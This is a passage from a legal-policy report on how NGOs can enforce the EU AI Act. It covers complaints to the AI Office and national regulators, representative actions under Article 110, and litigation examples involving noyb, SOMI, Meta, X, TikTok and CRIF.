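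It is less clear whether Article 79 binds the AI Office. Recital 33 of the EU's amending regulation states that the AI Office has "the same role and responsibility" as a market surveillance authority. However, Article 79 assigns the duty to evaluate to the authority "of a Member State", and the new Article 75a permits the AI Office to use its powers after a complaint but does not require it to.

National courts can't order the Commission to act, so the complainant would have to use Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They must first formally call on the Commission to act. If it hasn't defined its position after two months, they have another two months to go to the General Court. But an individual or NGO has to show that the Commission failed to adopt an act that is addressed to them or concerns them directly and individually. A fine or a recall order would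 be addressed to the company, so the complainant would have to show direct and individual concern. The Commission might also be able to end the case with a short letter declining to investigate, since the letter would define its position.

In *Guérin* (C-282/95 P, 1997), a competition law case, the CJEU held that someone who complains to the Commission about a cartel or similar abuse is entitled to a decision within a reasonable time and can challenge a rejection in court. That entitlement rests on procedural rules that give complainants a formal status. The AI Act has no similar rules for Article 85 complaints, so an NGO would be asking the court to create that status. There is no known ruling on this under the AI Act.

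The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers proceedings against providers of general-purpose AI models, requires the Commission to hear a downstream provider before closing a case that began with that downstream provider's complaint. NGOs do not have this right. An NGO that voluntarily sends the Commission documents about a model also agrees that the model provider's side may get access to them.

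According to Rijo, the separate draft rules for AI systems, which the Commission planned to adopt by the end of the year, cover access to the file, procedural safeguards and limitation periods. A hearing for complainants is not among these subjects. The changes the Future of Life Institute wants, including equal treatment on time limits, wouldn't give complainants a say in whether a case goes ahead either.

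The Commission may not have the power to add a hearing for complainants to these rules, because recital 33 mentions implementing rules only for limitation periods, access to the file and the disclosure of information. The AI Office could still choose to hear complainants. If it opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance, Article 75c requires it to close them with a formal decision. A complaint that never leads to proceedings doesn't result in such a decision.

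Complaining to the European Ombudsman is free. Any EU resident or organisation registered in the EU can complain about unreasonable delay or a failure to reply, but must contact the institution first. The Ombudsman can't order the AI Office to investigate a company, but can ask it to explain its conduct. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's weak monitoring of GDPR enforcement in Ireland. In early 2023, after the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission agreed to collect regular overviews of large cross-border investigations from data protection authorities. A reasoned reply seems a realistic request when an Article 85 complaint is ignored.

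### A complaint about a nudification tool

Suppose an NGO finds an app that turns ordinary photos of women into realistic nudes. The new ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

The NGO has to be careful when gathering evidence, because using an AI system to make such images without consent is also illegal. It could test the app on a photo of a volunteer who has agreed in writing. If the app produces a nude without checking for that agreement, that is useful evidence, because under recital 12 apps made for this purpose should collect reliable proof of consent. The NGO should not test for child sexual abuse material, because producing it is a crime.

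If the app is a stand-alone product built on another company's model, the complaint goes to a national authority. Article 79 should work well here because the risk to fundamental rights is obvious, so the authority would struggle to justify not evaluating the app. If the authority finds a breach, it must order the provider to fix the app or withdraw it.

That order may be hard to enforce. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. An anonymous operator outside Europe may ignore a regulator's letter. Regulation 2019/1020 lets authorities require that access to a website be restricted, as a last resort against a serious risk, so the complaint should ask for that as well.

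A woman whose photo someone has put through the app could also complain under the GDPR, or mandate an NGO to do so. She would need to show only that the operator processed her photo without a legal basis, not how the AI works. If her data protection authority did nothing for three months, she could sue it. But the authority would have the same trouble reaching an anonymous operator, and an order about her photo wouldn't necessarily take the app offline.

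If the tool is an image generator inside a very large social network, the AI Act complaint goes to the AI Office and becomes harder to prove. The platform will say that it never intended the generator to make nudes. To rebut this, the NGO could log many attempts with ordinary prompts, including some made after the platform received reports of misuse.

Under Recital 32, the AI Office should start its examination of such systems with the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires from large platforms. It can still investigate breaches of the AI Act, but officials may use information from proceedings under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An NGO should therefore submit its evidence separately under each law.

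If the AI Office doesn't respond, the NGO could try to persuade a national authority to make a formal request, which the AI Office must answer within four months. If the AI Office acts on the request, it should report major developments and the final outcome to the authority. The NGO would depend on the authority to pass this information on.

For the stand-alone app, the AI Act complaint looks like the better first step because it could get the whole product removed. Against the platform, a GDPR complaint would give the victim a right to an outcome, but a cross-border case can take years, as the Facebook complaint did. It would be sensible to file both complaints against the platform and rely on the GDPR one if the authorities do nothing.

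### The record so far

As of early December 2026, there is no known decision on an NGO complaint under the AI Act. Article 85 has applied for only four months, and the AI Office keeps complaints confidential, so undisclosed complaints may be pending.

The best-known attempt to enforce the Act concerned facial recognition at Budapest Pride. It did not use the right to complain, which did not yet apply. In March 2025 Hungary effectively banned LGBTQI+ demonstrations and allowed the police to identify participants by facial recognition. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* says nearly 50 human rights and digital-rights groups urged the Commission to act before the march that June. In September, ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act in* (2025) called for infringement proceedings against Hungary, with interim measures,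 before another Pride event in Pécs.

The legal dispute was about whether the police would identify people in real time. The Act prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with narrow exceptions, but doesn't ban the later analysis of recordings in the same way. A Commission spokesperson said the legality of the Hungarian plan would depend on which of the two the police used, Biometric Update reported in *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The NGOs argued that the identification was real-time because the Hungarian law allowed the police to film, identify and investigate people on the spot.

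The situation then changed for political reasons. A new Hungarian government took office in May 2026, and the authorities dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor for organising the march (Lavers, 2026, *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped*). In September, following an EU court ruling, the government moved to amend the child protection law behind the ban (Euronews, 2026, *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law after EU court ruling*). But the legal analysis *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* explains that the facial recognition rules are in separate acts. Neither the dropped charges nor the move to amend the law settled whether those rules breach the AI Act.

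An NGO can't force the Commission to open infringement proceedings. The CJEU held in *Star Fruit* (247/87, 1989) that the Commission is free to decide whether to pursue a member state, so a complainant can't sue over a refusal. noyb and the digital-rights group epicenter.works have asked the Commission to act against Austria for underfunding its data protection authority, and their complaint is still pending. An Article 85 complaint about police facial recognition would now go to a national authority instead, and that authority's independence would be very important because it would have to investigate its own country's police.

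The Commission has acted quickly on its own initiative. On the day the nudification ban took effect, it demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). No complaint about a breach of the ban could have prompted this, because the ban had only just begun to apply. The AI Office had already sent model providers its first information requests in August. The AI Office's ability to handle many complaints depends partly on staff. Recital 29 of the EU's amending regulation calls for enough permanent employees with technical expertise but leaves funding to the EU's budget procedure.

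According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, national authorities have been able to enforce the original prohibitions since 2 August 2025 if their governments had designated them. Denmark was ahead of most. In September 2026, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* announced that the agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry. An authority can start an inspection without a complaint, so these inspections don't in themselves show that complaints lead authorities to act.

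The announcement and B.T.'s August report that Denmark had no supervisor concern different rules. The Danish agency already supervises the prohibitions, but supervision of the transparency rules depended on the bill that lapsed. An NGO in Copenhagen can therefore probably get the agency to consider a complaint about a stand-alone nudification app, but it has nowhere in Denmark to complain about a local company's unlabelled deepfake until parliament passes a new bill.

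## Whether NGOs can go to court without a regulator

An NGO may still be able to sue a company when there is no regulator to complain to. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to a list of EU laws that qualified entities can enforce under Directive (EU) 2020/1828. Qualified entities are organisations that a member state has approved to bring representative actions (lawsuits on behalf of consumers). They don't have to wait for a regulator, and a court that accepts their case has to give a ruling.

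### What Article 110 allows

A qualified entity can ask for an injunction, which orders a company to stop an unlawful practice. The entity doesn't need a mandate from any consumer, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered a loss or that the company was at fault.

An NGO can also seek compensation for consumers, which is harder. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in to the action or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. The court must also be able to work out who belongs to the group.

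An injunction suits most of what the AI Act currently requires. For example, a customer who doesn't realise that a shop's chatbot is a machine rarely suffers a financial loss that anyone could calculate.

Article 110 has no start date of its own, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Qualified entities can now sue over any duty that applies, such as the transparency rules. It is less clear whether they can sue over a breach that ended before August 2026.

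The Directive works through national law, so an NGO should also check that the country's implementing law covers the AI Act. Germany's law on injunctions, for example, has a numbered list of the statutes it covers. When the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Meta, the court based the organisation's right to sue on items 13 (the GDPR) and 56 (the Digital Markets Act).

Article 110 might offer a way round the gap for general-purpose AI models, because it covers the whole Act, including Articles 53 to 55. A model provider would object that Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power, but the NGO could answer that Article 88 only divides the work among public authorities. The NGO would also have to show that the breach may harm consumers, which is probably easier to show for a missing safety evaluation than for a missing copyright policy. There is no known ruling on this.

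To qualify to sue across borders, an organisation must be non-profit and independent, and must have worked publicly for consumers for at least a year. noyb qualified in Austria and Ireland in December 2024 and says it can now bring actions in any member state. It had few alternatives in Austria because, according to the *Applied country report Austria 2024* (2024), the country's version of Article 80 of the GDPR doesn't let an NGO claim compensation for someone, even with that person's mandate. A digital-rights group that hasn't qualified could work with a consumer organisation that has.

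### People who are not consumers

The Directive protects consumers against businesses, so NGOs can't use Article 110 against a police force or a welfare office. Article 110 also doesn't help workers affected by their employer's software, because they aren't consumers of it.

| Use of AI | Representative action under the AI Act? | Other legal basis for a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and deepfakes in consumer services | Yes | GDPR, consumer law |
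| Credit scoring, life and health insurance | Yes, but high-risk duties only from December 2027 | GDPR |
| Hiring and monitoring of workers | No | GDPR, equality law |
| Welfare decisions | No | Public-law action against the state |
| Policing and migration | No | Challenge to the national law |

Nudification apps are a borderline case. Their users are consumers, but the victim is usually a woman who has never used the app. The Directive defines a consumer as a person who "acts" outside their trade or profession, and she hasn't acted. A court might read the definition broadly enough to include her, but it would be safer to add a claim under the GDPR.

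A post on the academic blog Transformative Private Law argues that some people may have no route to compensation when a model groups them by a predicted trait, such as being "likely defaulters" or prone to compulsive spending. They don't know that they belong to the group, and its membership changes as the model receives new data. To claim compensation under the GDPR, they must be identifiable people whose data a company has processed. To benefit from a representative action, they must be consumers, which rules out students ranked by a university's software and welfare recipients flagged for fraud by an algorithm. The AI Act mentions risks to "groups of persons" but gives those groups no right to sue.

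For an NGO that mainly wants to stop a system, the gap is narrower than this suggests. Once a company uses a prediction on a real applicant, it is processing that person's data, so the GDPR applies. The post also accepts that an injunction helps everyone affected, even if no one can identify them. The argument is strongest for compensation claims, because people who don't know that a model has grouped them won't join a lawsuit.

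The author therefore wants countries to include consumers automatically unless they opt out, and to sort claimants by category of harm. The author also wants courts to accept online support as evidence that an organisation represents people, as a Dutch court did with "likes" in a case against Oracle and Salesforce. The author has also proposed letting approved bodies, including trade unions, sue for groups that aren't consumers, and giving organisations that defend such groups priority when they complain under Article 85. Guidance might be enough to establish that priority, but most of the other proposals need legislation.

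Businesses fear that easier access to the courts would lead to abusive lawsuits. The author considers this exaggerated, since only approved organisations can sue, compensation follows actual losses and the loser pays both sides' costs. European payouts have also been low. After its emissions scandal, Volkswagen agreed to pay $14.7 billion in the United States over about 500,000 cars. Its settlements in Germany and the UK totalled about €1 billion, although the scandal affected more than 8.5 million people in Europe. However, payouts could also be low because good claims fail, so they are weak evidence of how many bad claims companies have to fight.

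### noyb against Meta and CRIF

noyb first used its new status to threaten a lawsuit. In May 2025 it sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter over the company's AI training plan. It calculated that damages of €500 for each of roughly 400 million users would come to about €200 billion. Meta went ahead anyway. In November 2026, the list of collective actions that noyb has to publish still showed the injunction as planned, with no court or filing date. The letter itself carried little cost risk, but a lawsuit would carry much more.

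Verbraucherzentrale NRW's defeat in Germany may have made noyb more cautious. In May 2025 the organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order against the same plan. The court accepted that it could sue but rejected its application as unfounded. An urgent ruling doesn't decide a full trial elsewhere, but Meta can cite it as a helpful precedent.

noyb's first lawsuit as a qualified entity is against the credit agency CRIF. It applied for an injunction at the Commercial Court in Vienna on 9 June 2026. According to noyb's *Secret scoring join CRIF class action now*, CRIF holds data on almost every adult in Austria but has no financial information on about 90% of the people in its database. It scores them mainly by age, gender and address, and mobile phone companies, banks and electricity suppliers use the results. noyb argues that CRIF needs people's consent, rarely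 informs them and buys addresses that brokers may sell only for marketing.

CRIF disputes this. Its data protection expert, Ingrid Francisco, says in News.at's *Datenschützer von Noyb klagen Kreditauskunftei CRIF* (2026) that people without negative records always get a middling positive score, which doesn't stop them from taking part in economic life. She also says the data protection authority has seen the scores and has not objected.

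The injunction would stop the practice in future, and applying for it suspends the time limit for claiming damages. noyb has to claim the damages in a separate action, which it was still planning in November. It expects about €500 per person, but each person has to sign up. News.at reports that noyb covers the legal costs and takes €39 from the compensation if it wins, or people can pay €19 in advance. noyb expects CRIF to contest admissibility through several courts before any judge considers the damages.

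noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Austria's highest civil court has ruled in several cases that credit agencies may not collect data from address publishers that process it for marketing. noyb had complained to the data protection authority about this trade in March 2021 and won, both there and at the Federal Administrative Court, but says the companies refused to comply. Such a refusal is a good reason to go to court directly. However, the decisive rulings came from ordinary lawsuits by a Viennese lawyer, and noyb's own action had not yet had a hearing in September.

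noyb is preparing a similar case in Germany. SCHUFA rejected its demands over what noyb calls a "shadow database" of old records, and noyb announced in September 2026 that it would seek an injunction.

### Damages claims against X

The Dutch foundation SOMI has sued X in both Germany and the Netherlands, with very different results. In Germany it demanded at least €750 per user over tracking and a software bug that allegedly linked accounts to phone numbers and email addresses. The Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed the action in April 2026. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) explains that German law only lets an organisation bundle claims that are essentially of the same kind. The court thought privacy damage depended too much on the individual, for example on how sensitive the data was and whether anyone had misused it, and refused to award even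 a uniform minimum payment. The Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 25 February 2027, according to Schebitz's *BGH prüft Abhilfeklage gegen X wegen Datenschutzverstößen* (2026).

The foundation SOMI sued X in Amsterdam in August 2024 on behalf of all Dutch users, over data breaches, targeted advertising and hate speech. SOMI (2026) reports that the court allowed the case to proceed in October 2026, after checking that the foundation could afford it and that its outside funders did not control it. SOMI and its funders bear the cost risk. The case took more than two years to reach this stage, and the court has not yet considered whether X broke the law.

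The Dutch route may become narrower. CMS describes a reference to the CJEU on whether Article 80 of the GDPR permits actions that include people unless they opt out. If it doesn't, organisations would need people's mandates or specific authorisation. An NGO that wants to change a practice could avoid much of this by asking only for an injunction. *Opportunities and difficulties for strategic litigation to advance digital rights* also warns that the admissibility rules for mass claims may make some of them unusable for strategic litigation.

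### Lawsuits that rely on the AI Act

SOMI also brought what may be the first collective actions to cite the AI Act. In February 2025, days after the first prohibitions took effect, SOMI's lawyers announced four actions in Germany against TikTok and X. Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025) argues that TikTok deliberately manipulates young users and so falls under the ban on manipulative AI systems. It puts the compensation at €500 to €2,000 for each of about 20 million German users, who can register free of charge.

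Article 110 did not yet apply, but Germany's law on collective damages claims extends beyond the EU's list. The ban is a hard one to start with, because SOMI would have to show that the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. No decision on TikTok is known, and the Berlin ruling on X was about damages under the GDPR.

Disputes involving the AI Act have also reached the CJEU, though no NGO started them. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian telecoms company that sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automated method of calculating fees fell under Article 86, the right to an explanation. The court in Sofia sent the CJEU 17 questions. In a separate case, C-245/25, one question EU Law Radar lists is whether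 an expert satisfies Article 86 by checking an algorithm's result against their own professional experience.

Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thinks neither case can succeed under Article 86 yet. That seems right, because the high-risk rules that article depends on don't apply yet. As of early December 2026, no NGO is known to have won a judgment based on the AI Act.

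### Injunctions under other laws

NGOs have had more success in court with other laws. The main precedent is the CJEU's ruling of April 2022 in C-319/20. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) had sued Meta over free games on Facebook, which got users to agree that the games' makers could take their data and post in their name. The CJEU held that Article 80(2) of the GDPR lets member states allow such lawsuits. The NGO need not identify a victim, as long as the processing could affect the rights of identifiable people. The ruling helps only in countries that allow these lawsuits, and it doesn't extend to compensation.

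vzbv later won part of a case against TikTok. A Berlin court banned the company in December 2025 from unlawfully using minors' data for personalised advertising without parental consent, according to MLex's *TikTok age checks for teenagers are insufficient, Berlin Court says* (2026). Courts can also apply the GDPR to chatbots. Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach*, reports that judges in Cologne barred Snap from using conversations with its My AI chatbot for advertising.

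The closest comparison to the AI Act is the Digital Services Act, because public authorities are its main enforcers too. The Commission supervises TikTok under that law, but a Bavarian consumer organisation still obtained an injunction against TikTok from the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg. heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg* explains that users had to scroll down to find the option for legally effective reports of illegal content. The court allowed an appeal. A company's unlabelled chatbot would make a similar first case under the AI Act, since anyone can document the breach and the NGO needn't prove damage.

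Such cases can still be slow. vzbv sued over Facebook's claim in 2015 that it was free of charge, and lost in the lower German courts. Beckmann (2026) reports in *EuGH-Generalanwältin* that an Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, agreed in November 2026 that users pay with their data. The CJEU has not yet ruled.

### Suing the state

When police, migration or welfare authorities use AI, an NGO has to sue the state. Dutch civil society groups did so over SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag people for possible welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague found that the law behind it breached the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Dutch law let the groups sue in the public interest, so the case did not have to involve consumers.

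An NGO can also challenge a national surveillance law in court and ask the judges to refer questions to the CJEU. Digital Rights Ireland and a group of Austrian claimants challenged their countries' data retention laws this way, and in 2014 the CJEU struck down the EU directive behind them. The Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's law on air passenger data, and in 2022 the CJEU ruled that authorities may not use self-learning AI that changes its passenger screening criteria without human intervention.

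An NGO could use the same route to test a national law on police facial recognition against the AI Act. But not every country lets NGOs challenge a law directly, and lower courts can usually decide whether to refer a question.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

ECNL's plan had also counted on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, as the Brussels lawyer Saba Parsa notes. Victims who sue under ordinary tort law now often have to prove fault and causation while the company holds the technical documentation.

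The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product, has its own rules on disclosing evidence and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself, so a woman rejected by a hiring tool because of her sex would still have to rely on equality law or the GDPR.
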